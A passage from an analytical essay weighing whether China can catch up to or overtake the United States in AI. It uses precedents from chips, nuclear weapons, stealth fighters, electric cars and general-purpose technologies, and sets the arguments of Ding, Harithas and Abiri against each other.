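China has overtaken established leaders in other industries. Its companies came to lead electric car production without mastering the petrol engine, and Huawei grew in telecoms by concentrating on internet calls instead of traditional switching equipment. Chinese wind turbine makers licensed European designs, then used a huge home market to become the world's largest. These cases suggest that China does well when an industry shifts to a new technology or when buyers care most about price.

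The large home market and price competition that helped countries catch up in chips are also present in AI. The change in technical direction isn't yet, because American companies lead in the new technology and aren't protecting an old one. To leap past them, a rival would probably need a way to build AI with far fewer advanced chips. Harithas thinks China will look for one and warns that the United States might not anticipate it.

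Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, doubts that reaching the frontier first is the right measure. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that almost every part of an economy can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he argues that economic leadership went to the country that spread such a technology most widely, and that training many engineers helped more than having a few star inventors.

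Japan is the most famous case of catching up in chips, but it gained much less from this than people expected. By the late 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan's lead in chips and consumer electronics would make it the leading economic power. Japan's productivity kept up with America's in industries that produced information technology, but it fell far behind in industries that used the technology heavily, and Japan's overall productivity growth stalled in the 1990s.

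In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), Ding applies this to AI and argues that the contest depends less on innovation than on implementation. He told China Leadership Monitor that Washington worries too much about stopping innovations from leaking, and that a return to party-led development would make it harder for China to spread AI among small and medium-sized businesses. His argument is persuasive about economic power over decades. It applies less to a model that can break into computer networks or speed up AI research, since one laboratory could use such a model long before most businesses adopted it. It also rests on three industrial revolutions, an even smaller sample than the chip cases.

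| Precedent | What it would predict for China in AI |
|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | Years behind without foreign machines and expertise |
| Nuclear weapons | Reaches the important threshold within a few years, even without parity |
| Stealth fighters | Stays well behind despite spying |
| Electric cars and wind turbines | Overtakes if the technology changes direction or low cost decides the market |
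| General-purpose technologies | The country that uses AI most widely gains more than the one that gets there first |

None of these predicts what has happened so far in AI, where the follower has stayed a few months behind year after year. Nuclear weapons and fighters come in generations that take years to develop, so we can learn little from their history about a lag that short.

### The best case on each side

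Harithas makes the best case for the analogy. In his view, Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier by combining smuggled chips, modified Nvidia chips and domestic ones, and this will stop working once a frontier model needs millions of accelerators. AI would then have the same conditions that kept most followers in chips from catching up: enormous fixed costs, a few indispensable suppliers and a leader rich enough to keep advancing. AI-run research would worsen the chip shortage, because automated researchers also need chips.

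The weak point in the comparison with chips is that reaching the AI frontier costs more than staying just behind it. Chinese developers have repeatedly matched older American models with a fraction of the original compute. Rising costs at the frontier could therefore keep China from taking the lead without making its lag much longer.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, takes the opposite view in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that AI is a kind of dual-use software and spreads too quickly for any lead to last. He mainly cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Lea at Bloomberg Intelligence reaches a similar conclusion from his figure of a 3 per cent gap on LiveBench.

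Abiri's figure is a percentage, which is poor evidence of a lag, and it dates from around the time of DeepSeek's R1, after which the gap widened again. He is also arguing that countries shouldn't give up safety rules for speed, which is easier to defend if leads are short-lived. The months-long lags support him better than his own figure does. Four years of chip controls have not kept Chinese models even a year behind for long.

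But a rival can have a short lag without ever catching up. xAI has reached the frontier, and Chinese developers have come close several times without taking a lasting lead. Abiri's evidence suggests that an American lead does little to stop a rival from reaching similar capabilities soon afterwards. The evidence is much weaker on whether that rival can get in front, which may depend on having enough chips to try things nobody else has tried.
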